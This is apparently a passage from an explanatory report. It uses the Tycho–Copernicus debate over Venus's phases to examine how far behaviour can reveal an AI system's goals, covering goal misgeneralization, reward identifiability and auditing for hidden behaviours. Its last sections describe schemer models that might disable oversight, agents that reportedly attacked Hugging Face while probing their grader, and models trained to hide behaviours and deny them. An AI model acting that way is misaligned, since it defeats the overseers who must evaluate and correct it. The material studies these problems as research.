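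Marius arrived at Tycho's arrangement only partly through the telescope. He wrote that his own view of the universe, "in general identical with that of Tycho", had suggested the discovery about the moons' timing to him. Through the telescope he then found a second argument in the apparent disks of the stars, which he took as a sign that they are too near for Copernicus to be right. He did agree with Galileo that the stars, unlike the planets, shine by their own light.

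Pressure from Rome cannot explain Marius's choice, because he worked for a Protestant court and published two years before the Church acted against Copernicus's book. His case is therefore better evidence than any Jesuit's that a capable observer could accept everything the telescope showed about Venus and still think the Earth was at rest.

### Riccioli's compromise

Riccioli's *Almagestum Novum*, or "New Almagest", of 1651 opens with an engraving that shows how he judged the rival planetary systems. Nazé describes Ptolemy's system lying on the ground while a balance weighs Copernicus's system against one with a central Earth and favors the latter. In the winning system, Mercury, Venus and Mars circle the Sun, as in Tycho's, but Jupiter and Saturn circle the Earth.

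Nazé explains that Riccioli divided the planets this way because Jupiter and Saturn had satellites, while the other three had no known ones. He therefore regarded Jupiter and Saturn as worlds in their own right. This distinction no longer holds, because astronomers found two moons of Mars in 1877. The satellites he attributed to Saturn were presumably the two companions Galileo had reported, since astronomers did not find a true moon of Saturn until 1655.

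Neither the phases of Venus nor the positions of Jupiter and Saturn could settle this division. In Tycho's system, Jupiter moves on a large circle around the Sun, and the Sun moves on a smaller circle around the Earth. An astronomer can add the two motions in the opposite order, so that Jupiter moves on an epicycle the size of the Sun's circle, and the centre of that epicycle moves around the Earth on the large circle. Jupiter follows the same path either way. Saying that Jupiter circles the Earth implies a different distance for it only if the epicycle is larger or smaller than the Sun's circle.

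Jupiter's moons could reveal such a difference. They go dark when they enter Jupiter's shadow, which points directly away from the Sun. The times of these eclipses therefore give Jupiter's phase angle, which can't be seen from its nearly full disk. The angle reaches about 11 degrees if Jupiter is as far away as Copernicus's proportions require, but only about 6 degrees with Ptolemy's distances.

Riccioli had other reasons for keeping the Earth at rest. He collected 126 arguments, 49 for Copernicus and 77 against, and dismissed most of them as weak. Only two of the arguments against Copernicus were religious, and he rejected both. Nazé reports that the few arguments he considered unanswered all favored a resting Earth. Some concerned the distances and sizes of the stars, and others the Earth's daily rotation. If the Earth turns, a stone dropped from a high tower should not land exactly below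 the point of release. A cannonball fired north or south should swerve, because the ground moves faster near the equator than near the poles. Riccioli thought the swerve would be large enough to notice and knew that gunners had never reported one.

Riccioli was right that both effects exist, but they are much smaller than he supposed. None of these arguments involved Venus. As a Jesuit writing after the Church restricted the teaching of Copernicus, he was not free to endorse the Copernican system, so we can learn little from his verdict alone about how the evidence stood. His reasons are more informative because others could check them and he did not base them on religion.

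### Mercury's phases

Galileo's claim that Mercury "unquestionably" circles the Sun remained an inference for almost thirty years. In November 1631 the French astronomer Pierre Gassendi watched the planet cross the face of the Sun as a small black dot. This showed that Mercury is sometimes closer to Earth than the Sun is. Ptolemy and Copernicus had both said so, and the observation therefore did not support one over the other.

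The earliest report of Mercury's phases that Riccioli collected came from Giovanni Battista Zupi, a Jesuit in Naples, who saw them in 1639. Johannes Hevelius observed them in Danzig in 1644. Neuhäuser and Neuhäuser list the phases of Mercury among Marius's observations. Marius died in 1624, so if they are right, he saw the phases at least fifteen years before Zupi.

The long wait is understandable. Mercury appears about 7 seconds of arc wide when it is half-lit at its average distance from the Sun, while Venus appeared 24 seconds wide when Galileo saw it as a semicircle. A telescope like his would have blurred most of Mercury's shape. Observers also usually have to look for Mercury low in the twilight, where the air makes the image unsteady.

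Once observers could make out Mercury's phases, the conflict with Ptolemy was even sharper than it was for Venus. With Ptolemy's distances, Mercury would never be more than about 6% lit, so even a half-lit Mercury was far fuller than those distances allowed.

Observers had now seen that Mercury circles the Sun, which Galileo had only assumed. Capella, Tycho and Copernicus had all held this view. The result added no evidence for Galileo's larger claim about Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, or for the motion of the Earth.

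### The systems still standing

The table lists the main arrangements that fit the phases of both Venus and Mercury. In all of them the Moon circles the Earth.

| System | Planets circling the Sun | Planets circling the Earth | What the Earth does | Defended by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copernican | All five, and the Earth | None | Turns daily and circles the Sun yearly | Galileo, Kepler |
| Tychonic | All five | None | Rests | Marius |
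| Tychonic with a turning Earth | All five | None | Turns daily but stays in place | Longomontanus, Tycho's former assistant |
| Riccioli's | Mercury, Venus, Mars | Jupiter, Saturn | Rests | Riccioli |
| Capellan | Mercury, Venus | Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | Rests | Martianus Capella, in antiquity |

The systems differ over the outer planets and the Earth, and the phases of Venus and Mercury don't help resolve those differences. The Capellan system remained possible, but it was less appealing than Tycho's, which explained the movements of the outer planets in the same way as those of Venus.

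The historians Flavia Marcacci and Christopher Graney describe the debate after 1611 as one between Copernicus and Tycho. In *How Marius Was Right and Galileo Was Wrong*, Graney calls these the two most prominent candidates to replace Ptolemy. This describes the debate better than the title of Galileo's *Dialogue*, which names the Ptolemaic and Copernican systems, though Tycho's side included several related systems, including Riccioli's.

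Astronomers also took Tycho's system seriously long after 1610. Many Jesuits adopted it, and Nazé notes that they carried it as far as China. Robert Hooke still treated it with respect in 1674, when he tried to prove by observation that the Earth moves, and Johann Doppelmayr treated it with respect in a celestial atlas of 1742.

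## Did the phases favour Copernicus over Tycho at all?

The systems of Copernicus and Tycho predict identical phases of Venus, so any observed phase would count equally for or against both. Some people have still argued that Copernicus gained more from the discovery, either because he had predicted it or because Tycho's system was a patched-up compromise. Calculating how the phases change the probability of each system makes these arguments easier to judge.

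### A calculation with three systems

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the new probability of a hypothesis H after an observation E:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E).

P(H), the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before the observation. P(E given H), the likelihood, is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

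Suppose an astronomer in the summer of 1610 gives Ptolemy's system a probability of 0.60, Tycho's 0.25 and Copernicus's 0.15. These numbers are invented, and nobody at the time calculated this way. Over the next few months he learns that Venus has both gibbous and crescent phases, which is impossible in Ptolemy's system and certain in the other two.

| System | Prior | Likelihood of the phases | Prior × likelihood | New probability |
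|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tycho | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Copernicus | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

The products add up to 0.40, and dividing each by this sum makes each surviving system two and a half times as probable as before. The odds therefore remain 5 to 3 in favour of Tycho's system over Copernicus's.

The ratio stays the same whatever the priors are. Writing out the rule for two hypotheses and dividing one by the other removes P(E), which leaves

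new ratio = old ratio × ratio of the likelihoods.

The last term is always 1 for Tycho and Copernicus. Observing the phases of Venus with a better telescope or for another cycle, or observing those of Mercury, would therefore leave the old ratio unchanged.

Two astronomers can therefore follow the same rule, accept the same phases and still disagree. A firm believer in a resting Earth who started with probabilities of 0.90 for Ptolemy, 0.09 for Tycho and 0.01 for Copernicus would end with 0.90 for Tycho and 0.10 for Copernicus. A firm Copernican who started with 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90 would end with 0.08 for Tycho and 0.92 for Copernicus. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning from the phases. Laudan makes the general point that if two theories start with different priors, the same confirming observations leave them with different probabilities.

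### What if an assumption failed?

A likelihood of zero is too strict for Ptolemy, because the telescope might have misled Galileo or Venus might have had light of its own. Suppose there was a 1% chance that some auxiliary assumption had failed in a way that made Ptolemy's Venus look just as Galileo described. Ptolemy's product is then 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.006 and the total is 0.406, so his system has a probability of about 1.5%. Tycho's has 61.6% and Copernicus's 36.9%, so the ratio between them is still 5 to 3.

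One percent is generous, but even an astronomer who thought Ptolemy's system had a 10% chance of producing the appearances Galileo described would end up only 13% confident in it. To still think the system more likely right than wrong, he would have to put that chance above two in three.

Confirmation by other observers helps only if their errors were independent. If the Jesuits in Rome had a separate 1% chance of a fault that produced the same false phases, the chance of both faults would be 0.01%, and the probability of Ptolemy's system would fall from 1.5% to about 0.015%. If the fault affected all telescopes alike, or if everyone was wrong about the light of Venus, the second set of observations would repeat the first mistake and the probability would stay at 1.5%.

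### A system nobody had thought of

The calculation also assumes that one of the three systems is true, but an astronomer might suspect that nobody has thought of the right one yet. Philosophers call this the problem of unconceived alternatives. According to PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, the problem goes back to work by Lawrence Sklar in 1975, and Kyle Stanford revived it in 2001.

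Suppose the astronomer reserves a prior of 20% for such a system and shrinks the other priors in proportion, to 0.48, 0.20 and 0.12. The result depends on how probable the phases would be if the unknown system were true.

| Likelihood of the phases under the unknown system | Tycho | Copernicus | Unknown system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 58.8% | 35.3% | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 23.8% |
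| 1 | 38.5% | 23.1% | 38.5% |

If the likelihood is above 0.4, the phases make it more probable that all three known systems are wrong. But nobody can say which row is correct. Magnus (2003), in *Underdetermination and the Claims of Science*, explains that "none of the above" is too vague a hypothesis for anyone to work out how an observation bears on it. His example is the nineteenth-century dispute over whether light is waves or particles. The discovery of a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow was evidence for waves over particles, but observers could not tell how it changed the probability of a theory that nobody had stated.

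The 5 to 3 ratio is the same in every row, so an astronomer could compare Tycho with Copernicus without knowing what else might be possible, although he could not say how probable either of them was. He would have been wise to leave some probability for arrangements other than these three. Riccioli published one in 1651, and it predicted the phases with certainty.

### Did a moving Earth become more probable?

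In the three-system calculation, the phases raise the probability that the Earth moves from 0.15 to 0.375 and lower the probability that it rests, as both Ptolemy and Tycho held, from 0.85 to 0.625. The phases therefore favour Copernicus if "the Earth rests" is treated as a single hypothesis. If the Earth rests, the phases had a probability of only 0.25/0.85, or about 0.29, because most of the 0.85 belonged to Ptolemy's system, which forbids them. If the Earth moves, their probability was 1, about 3.4 times as high.

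This gain comes entirely from the elimination of Ptolemy. An astronomer who had already given up Ptolemy for Tycho had no probability left on Ptolemy to redistribute, so the phases gave him no reason to change his mind about the Earth. Many of Ptolemy's remaining followers would not have changed their minds much either. Those who trusted him because they were sure that the Earth rests had more reason to turn to Tycho than to Copernicus. For the firm believer in a resting Earth described above, the phases raise the probability of a moving Earth only from 1% to 10%.

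Galileo was therefore justified in saying that the phases supported Copernicus, provided he was comparing Copernicus with Ptolemy alone or with everyone who held that the Earth does not move.

### Did Copernicus predict the phases?

Many people think a theory deserves extra credit for predicting something before anyone has seen it. The philosopher Karl Popper made this a rule. In Laudan's summary, an observation is a good test of a theory that predicted it but no test at all of a theory devised afterwards.

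Venus would be a triumph of this kind if Copernicus had answered his critics by predicting the phases, as John Keill claimed in 1718. Rosen shows that later astronomers took the story seriously. In November 1846 George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, praised the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier for telling observers exactly where to look for Neptune, then undiscovered. Airy said there had been no astronomical prediction so bold since Copernicus declared that better eyesight would reveal the phases of Venus. He had taken the story from an old textbook on optics. After Augustus De Morgan told him that Copernicus's works did not support it, Airy added a correction to the printed speech.

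A milder version of the claim persisted after De Morgan's correction. In 1957 Thomas Kuhn wrote that Copernicus had noted, in Book I, chapter 10 of *On the Revolutions*, that a detailed view of Venus could give direct information about the shape of its orbit. Rosen points out that the translation of that chapter in Kuhn's own book contains no such remark.

Even without the legend, the phases were new to every astronomer in 1610, and Copernicus's system had implied them since 1543. But Tycho published his system in 1588, two decades before the telescope, so he could not have adjusted it to fit them. By Popper's rule, the phases were as good a test of Tycho's system as of Copernicus's. The claim they tested, that Venus circles the Sun, was older than both systems. Martianus Capella had held it in antiquity.

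Castelli's prediction of the phases doesn't favour Copernicus over Tycho, even though he worked it out from Copernicus's system before hearing that anyone had seen them. His reasoning used only the fact that Venus is sometimes on the near side of the Sun and sometimes on the far side, which is also true in Tycho's system. A follower of Tycho as alert as Castelli could have made the same prediction by the same reasoning.

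### Was Tycho's system only a patch?

Another argument is that Copernicus explained many facts with one idea, while Tycho adapted Copernicus's results to a stationary Earth. Retrograde motion is the best evidence for the unity of Copernicus's system. Each planet usually drifts eastward against the stars, but at regular intervals it stops, moves westward for weeks or months, and then turns eastward again.

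| Planet | Average time from one backward movement to the next | Typical length of the backward movement |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 116 days | 14° |
| Venus | 584 days | 16° |
| Mars | 780 days | 16° |
| Jupiter | 399 days | 10° |
| Saturn | 378 days | 7° |

In Copernicus's system an outer planet appears to move backward when the faster Earth overtakes it, which always happens when the planet is opposite the Sun. The slower the planet, the sooner the Earth catches up with it again, so the interval between backward movements shrinks toward a year from Mars to Saturn. The backward movement also covers less of the sky, because the same shift in the Earth's position changes the direction of a more distant planet less. Ptolemy could match all these facts, but only by choosing the size and speed of each planet's epicycle to fit.

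The philosophers Imre Lakatos and Elie Zahar argued in the 1970s that connections like these gave Copernicus's system immediate support, although astronomers had known the facts since antiquity. Pine, in *Lakatos, Parameter Determination, and the End of Infallibilism*, explains why Lakatos needed the argument. Lakatos judged a research programme by whether it predicted new facts that observers then confirmed. On his earlier definition of a new fact, Copernicus's programme had no such success before the phases of Venus, so Kepler and Galileo would have had no good reason to become Copernicans in the 1590s. Zahar proposed that a long-familiar fact should also count as new if a theory explains it without having been built to do so.

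Lakatos illustrated the idea with two imaginary astronomers in or before 1520 who have never seen a planet move backward because the Polish skies are too cloudy. One puts the planets on circles around the Sun and the other puts them on circles around the Earth. When reports of backward movements arrive from the Mediterranean, they confirm the first astronomer's system, and the second astronomer has to start modifying the Earth-centred one to account for them.

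Crupi (2023), in *The case of early Copernicanism*, gives a stricter version that does not depend on what Copernicus had in mind when he devised his system. On his test, a fact strongly supports a theory if it follows from the theory combined with an independent observation, but not from the theory alone. For example, Mars sometimes stands 90 degrees from the Sun. A Copernican can conclude from this that the path of Mars encloses the Earth's, and therefore that Mars moves backward whenever it is opposite the Sun. Someone who assumes only that everything circles the Earth cannot infer this. Crupi finds nine such facts, all visible without a telescope and all in favour of Copernicus. He also quotes Kepler, who praised Copernicus's system in 1596 for letting an astronomer infer one phenomenon from another.

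### Tycho had the same connections

In Lakatos's story, the first astronomer has only one opponent, who uses simple circles around the Earth. The philosopher Neil Thomason objected in 1992 that Lakatos and Zahar had ignored Tycho. In Tycho's system the planets also circle the Sun, and every planet has the same motion relative to the Earth as in Copernicus's. *Galileo's Double Star* concludes that Tycho's system therefore kept the advantages of Copernicus's. Pine adds Tycho to the story as a third astronomer, who predicts the backward movements, the changes in the planets' brightness and a full phase for Venus. This astronomer also expects no yearly shift in the stars, and he finds none.

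Crupi answers Thomason by treating Tycho's system as a minor variant of Ptolemy's. He argues that an astronomer can turn Ptolemy's system into Tycho's by moving the Sun to the centre of the epicycles of Mercury and Venus and leaving the planets' paths around the Earth as they are. Both systems share the core idea that everything circles a resting Earth, and this idea alone does not imply the nine facts.

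This classification is open to doubt, because subtracting the Earth's position turns Copernicus's system into Tycho's just as easily, so Tycho's could equally well be called a variant of Copernicus's. If the core of Tycho's system is that the planets circle the Sun, in Copernicus's order, while the Sun circles the Earth, all nine facts follow from it with the same help from observation. Crupi himself says the difference between Tycho and Ptolemy was immaterial only for the evidence available before Galileo discovered the phases.

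Crupi does not apply his test to the phases, but doing so gives a similarly divided result. Venus never stands opposite the Sun, so a Copernican can infer that its path lies inside the Earth's and that it must show every phase. The claim that everything circles the Earth does not alone imply this, but Tycho's system does. The phases favour Copernicus only over the general claim that the Earth is at rest, as in the calculation where they were 3.4 times as probable if the Earth moves.

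An astronomer may still find Copernicus's system more natural than Tycho's, as Galileo did. In a letter of 1614 that Crupi quotes, Galileo wrote that Tycho's system kept the main difficulties that had driven people away from Ptolemy's. He named the observations of Venus among his reasons for being certain of Copernicus's system, along with sunspots, the moons of Jupiter and Copernicus's own arguments.

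All the facts in the argument from unity were old by 1610, so any support they gave Copernicus belongs in the priors. If they had led our astronomer to give Copernicus 0.27 and Tycho 0.13, with 0.60 for Ptolemy as before, the phases would have raised Copernicus to 0.675 and Tycho to 0.325. Copernicus would have been about twice as probable as Tycho both before and after the phases were seen.

Crupi, who supports the argument from unity, raises a difficulty about how much weight it deserves. The Greeks knew the nine facts by the third century BC, when Aristarchus proposed that the Earth circles the Sun, yet historians generally agree that his system won little support. If the facts were such good evidence, Greek astronomers should have been impressed. Crupi prefers the historian Lucio Russo's theory that they were impressed, but that the writings showing it have not survived. He concedes that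 this is far from the mainstream view.

Pine has a simpler explanation for the sixteenth century. Astronomers had not yet agreed that a good theory must tie the planets' motions together so tightly. Most of those who read Copernicus in the first decades wanted to calculate positions and said little about the unity of his system. They also had to weigh it against a physics in which a heavy Earth could not move, and against the lack of any observed shift in the stars. This explanation doesn't depend on lost writings, and it fits the way Tycho argued.

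Martin Carrier suggests in *Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube* that when theories fit the observations equally well, scientists' choice between them reveals which other qualities they value. On this view, Galileo's choice shows how much he valued an orderly arrangement, and Tycho's how much he valued agreement with the physics of his day.

### Equal fit and equal support

Philosophers call this contrastive underdetermination, in which the same evidence fits two or more rival hypotheses equally well. Stanford, in *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, contrasts it with holist underdetermination, which Ptolemy's defenders could appeal to when they questioned the telescope or the light of Venus. The choice between Tycho and Copernicus is contrastively underdetermined even if every auxiliary assumption is true.

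Laudan separates two claims in answer to some writers who have concluded from contrastive underdetermination that evidence can never settle anything. The weaker claim is that for any theory and any evidence in its favour, at least one rival has equally good support. The stronger claim is that every rival does. Only the stronger claim would make evidence useless for choosing between theories, and the phases are a clear counterexample to it, because they ruled out Ptolemy while leaving Tycho as a rival to Copernicus.

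Laudan also distinguishes four ways a theory can relate to an observation. The theory can be compatible with the observation, imply it, explain it or be supported by it, and the first two do not guarantee the others. For instance, the hypothesis of a half-glowing Venus, which could have saved Ptolemy's arrangement, implies the observed phases as strictly as Copernicus's system does, but the phases do not support it.

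Tycho's system differs from this invention because he published it before anyone knew about the phases and had reasons for it that did not involve them. The phases therefore supported his system as much as Copernicus's, since both fit them equally well. The two systems were not necessarily equally supported overall, because that also depended on the stars, on physics and on how much an astronomer cared about unity.

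### Would the tie last?

Magnus describes any case of underdetermination by three things: the rival theories, the standard for choosing responsibly between them, and the range of circumstances in which nobody can make the choice, which he calls the scope. The tie is permanent if the scope includes every possible observation, but it may only reflect unfinished research if the scope is limited to what people can observe at present. Most cases lie in between.

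Tycho's and Copernicus's systems predict the same phases of Venus and the same relative positions of the Sun, the Earth and the planets, so these observations could never decide between them. The yearly shift of the stars could, once astronomers were able to detect it.

The disagreement about the stars also shows that Tycho's and Copernicus's theories are distinct. Magnus discusses Quine's proposal that two descriptions express the same theory if a systematic change of vocabulary turns one into the other. A physicist who swapped the words "electron" and "proton" throughout a textbook would not have a new theory of the atom. Tycho's and Copernicus's accounts of the planets nearly meet this condition, since a single subtraction converts one into the other. But Magnus notes that a difference in predictions is enough to make two theories distinct.

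A follower of Tycho could remove the difference by letting all the stars share the Sun's yearly motion around the Earth. His system would then predict the same shift as Copernicus's, restoring the tie. Magnus points out that somebody can always restore a tie by revising one of the rivals in this way, so whether a tie is permanent depends partly on which theories are being compared. Tycho did not propose this revision, which would have meant giving up his best argument for a resting Earth.

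### What could separate the two systems?

Only evidence that was more probable on one system than on the other could help decide between them. The first such evidence was the apparent size of the stars, which favoured Tycho until astronomers learned that it was an effect of optics. An astronomer who thought those sizes four times as probable on Tycho's system would have moved from odds of 5 to 3 in Tycho's favour to 20 to 3, or a probability of 87%.

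Isaac Newton's *Principia* of 1687 then supplied a physics in which the Sun and the Earth pull on each other and both circle a point very near the centre of the far heavier Sun. In the 1720s the English astronomer James Bradley found aberration, a yearly shift of about 20 seconds of arc to either side in the apparent positions of stars, caused by the Earth's motion across the path of their light. In 1838 Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel announced the first convincing measurement of a star's annual parallax, only about a third of a second of arc.

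Historians and philosophers disagree about when astronomers first had good reason to choose Copernicus. Crupi quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who thought Tycho's system was clearly the best available until Newton, and the historian Noel Swerdlow, who held that Copernicus already had many very good reasons in his own lifetime. The phases of Venus cannot settle that disagreement, because they leave the odds between Tycho and Copernicus exactly as they were.

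## What does the case show about tests of an AI system's goals?

Researchers who want to know what an AI system is trying to bring about usually have to infer it from what the system does. They start with a goal hypothesis, a claim about the system's aim that would explain its behaviour, and look for a situation where that aim predicts something they can check. If the system does something else, that counts against the hypothesis, as the sight of Venus more than half-lit counted against Ptolemy's arrangement. But the test doesn't rule out any rival hypothesis that predicted the observed behaviour, just as the phases of Venus ruled out neither Tycho's system nor Copernicus's. The comparison with Venus is this report's own.

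### A coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, a program that chooses its own actions, to play the video game CoinRun. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and adjusting itself to earn more of a numerical reward. It started each level at the left and had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which was worth 10 points and was the only source of reward. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

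In those levels, "get the coin" and "go right" predict the same behaviour. Watching the agent play more of them could not show which goal it had, just as more records of Venus's position in the sky could not establish its distance. The researchers then moved the coin to random places within reach. The agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies competently. So "get the coin" was the wrong description of its goal, even though training had never rewarded anything else.

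The agent still picked up many coins, since the coin often lies on the way. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and reports that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small advantage may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The missed coins are therefore much better evidence than the collected ones. Suppose an agent that really sought the coin would get it in 95% of levels (an invented figure). That agent would be only 1.7 times as likely as the baseline agent to collect a coin, but about one-ninth as likely to miss one.

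### Which goal was left?

An agent that runs to the end of the level could be pursuing any of several goals. To test whether their agent was heading for the tall wall that the coin had always been next to, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. An agent whose goal was the wall should have stopped there or come back after passing through it. Their agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time.

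This rules out "go to the wall" and leaves "move right", but the agent might instead have been moving away from its starting point, or toward parts of the level it had not yet seen. Either goal would produce the same run through the wall. A mirror-image level, with the start at the right, would help, because an agent that moves away from its start would run left. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives could explain what they saw, but they needed only to show that the agent was competently pursuing something other than the coin.

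The researchers also looked inside the agent, where an "actor" chooses the moves and a "critic" estimates how much reward is still to come. The actor learns from those estimates. They were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. When the wall was passable, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached it, but the actor kept running. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic alone would have concluded that the goal was to reach the wall, and would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

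The same paper describes a maze in which the agent had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so "reach a line" was a poor description of its goal. The result fits both "reach something yellow" and "stay away from red", and telling them apart would need a further test with other colours.

### Rewards that no behaviour can tell apart

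The goals in CoinRun would lead an agent to act differently in some situations, so a new situation can separate them. Langosco and colleagues, following Amin and Singh, call this experimental unidentifiability. They contrast it with representational unidentifiability, where two reward functions (rules that assign a number to each step an agent takes) rank all possible courses of action in the same way.

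Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which changes to a reward function are guaranteed to leave the best behaviour as it was. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one. Another is to add a term for each step that depends only on where the step begins and ends:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s is the state before the action a, and s′ is the state after it. R is the original reward and R′ is the new one. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The potential Φ can assign any number to each state. Changing the reward in this way is called potential-based shaping, and engineers use it to give a learning agent hints without changing what it should learn to do.

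Suppose an agent is in room A or room B and at each step either stays or moves to the other room. Its original reward is 1 for each step it stays in B and 0 otherwise. Let γ be 0.9 and the potential be 0 in A and 10 in B.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |

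The two columns suggest different motives. The original reward is positive for being in B, while the shaped reward is positive for arriving, zero for staying and negative for leaving. Yet under both, the best behaviour is to go to B and stay there. From A, going at once gives a total of 9 under either reward, and waiting one step first gives 8.1. From B, staying gives 10 under the original reward and 0 under the shaped one. Leaving and coming straight back gives 8.1 and −1.9, so staying is better by 1.9 in both cases.

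The added terms cancel along any route, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, which counts γ times as much, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and later terms cancel in the same way. Every route from the same starting state therefore changes in value by the same amount, so the best route stays the best. Likewise, the subtraction that turns Copernicus's arrangement into Tycho's leaves every distance between the bodies unchanged.

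Without the fine for leaving B, the agent would earn 9 each time it arrived there and would do best by shuttling between the rooms forever. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in reward shaping to bonuses that do not come from a potential. They also prove that, without more knowledge of the environment, only changes that come from a potential are guaranteed to be harmless.

Watching the agent learn may not help either. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two learners. One receives shaping rewards based on a potential, in addition to the original rewards. The other receives only the original rewards but starts with estimates of each action's value based on the same potential. The two make the same updates throughout, and their behaviour is indistinguishable for a broad class of methods of choosing actions.

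One could argue that the original and shaped rewards are two descriptions of a single goal if they rank every choice the same way in every environment. Tycho and Copernicus disagreed more substantially, since their systems made different predictions about the stars.

### How much can behaviour narrow down?

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly how much an observer with unlimited data could learn about a reward function. If the agent always acts optimally, the observer can learn only which actions are best in each state. In the two-room example, the observer could not tell a reward of 1 for staying in B from a reward of 50.

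An observer can learn more about an agent's rewards if the agent makes mistakes. In a common model of such errors, an action becomes exponentially rarer the more reward it loses. If the agent follows this model, then at one setting it mistakenly stays in A 29% of the time and leaves B 13% of the time, under both the original and the shaped reward. Doubling all the rewards leaves the best actions unchanged but reduces those errors to 14% and 2%. An observer who knew how error-prone the agent was could therefore recover the scale of its rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that the observer still could not detect shaping, or any change that averages out over the chance outcomes of an action.

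Observing the agent in different environments also helps, because a reward function that fits its behaviour in one may not fit it in another. But the uncertainty can return when the agent moves to a new environment. If a locked door has always kept it out of a third room, we can't tell from its behaviour how much reward it attaches to being there. Skalse and colleagues show that much smaller changes can cause the same problem. When the reward depends on where an action leads, and the new environment changes where actions lead, data from the old environment may leave the rewards for those actions essentially unconstrained.

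The observer must also make assumptions about what the agent believes, just as the case against Ptolemy assumed that the telescope was reliable. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives an example in which the goal is known and the beliefs are not. A medical AI chooses between two treatments, X and Y, and aims for the best average outcome. It knows exactly how well each works for its present patients. The observer has to predict which treatment it will choose for patients who also take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a good level.

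| Patients | Success with X | Success with Y | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present patients | 40% | 60% | Y |
| With the second drug, if the AI believes it helps Y | 20% | 80% | Y |
| With the second drug, if the AI believes it helps X | 80% | 40% | X |

Both beliefs fit everything the AI has done and seen so far, so even an observer who knew its goal perfectly could not predict its choice. If the AI then chose X, the observer could not conclude that its goal had changed.

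Bellot and colleagues also derive a condition under which past behaviour rules out a choice in new circumstances. The condition is easier to meet if those circumstances were already common in the data. If most of the present patients had naturally had good blood pressure, for example, the observer would have had a better chance of excluding one treatment. The result applies to agents that choose optimally given their own goals and beliefs, and that correctly understand the effects of their actions in the environment where the observer watched them, but real systems may do neither.

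### Different motives, same training

Large language models raise the same problem in a less tidy form. Mallen and Shlegeris proposed a "behavioral selection model" in December 2025, which a follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, restates. The idea is that training keeps whatever patterns of thinking lead to actions that training favours, so several motives can survive if they lead to the same actions. The post describes three:

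- Fitness-seekers aim at reward, or at having influence once the system is in use.
- Schemers want that influence only as a means to some other long-term goal.
- Kludges are collections of narrower aims that happened to pay off in training, such as telling users what they want to hear.

All three would exploit a flaw in a task's scoring if they could. Catching a model doing this is evidence against the hypothesis that it only wants to do the task as intended, but weak evidence about which of the three it is. The difference matters after training, because a schemer might try to disable oversight when it has a real opportunity, while a kludge is unlikely to pursue such an unfamiliar strategy competently.

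The post's claim that the motives produce the same behaviour assumes that training has found the single best behaviour. Actual training falls short of this, so the motives might lead to different mistakes, as different reward scales did in the two-room example. According to the post, the model also leaves out how an AI's reflection might change its motives, and this reflection might be the main cause of those motives.

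METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face in July 2026 and judged that the agents were trying to learn more about the system that was grading them, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). A fitness-seeker, a schemer or a kludge could each have had that immediate purpose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to ask after such incidents, among other questions, whether an agent would have gone further under different circumstances. The three kinds of agent are more likely to behave differently from one another under those circumstances than in the attack itself.

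The investigators also could not be sure their instrument was reliable, because they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to read the records. They noticed no specific cases of it lying, but said they were "not confident we would have detected it". Galileo's critics could check his telescope more directly, by looking at a building through it and then walking up to the building.

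### Looking inside the model

Astronomers could study only the light from Venus, but AI researchers can examine the inside of the system they are testing. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country, and then trained the models not to admit it. A separate AI investigator questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour was right.

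| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue many varied pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Starting many of the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Altering its internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

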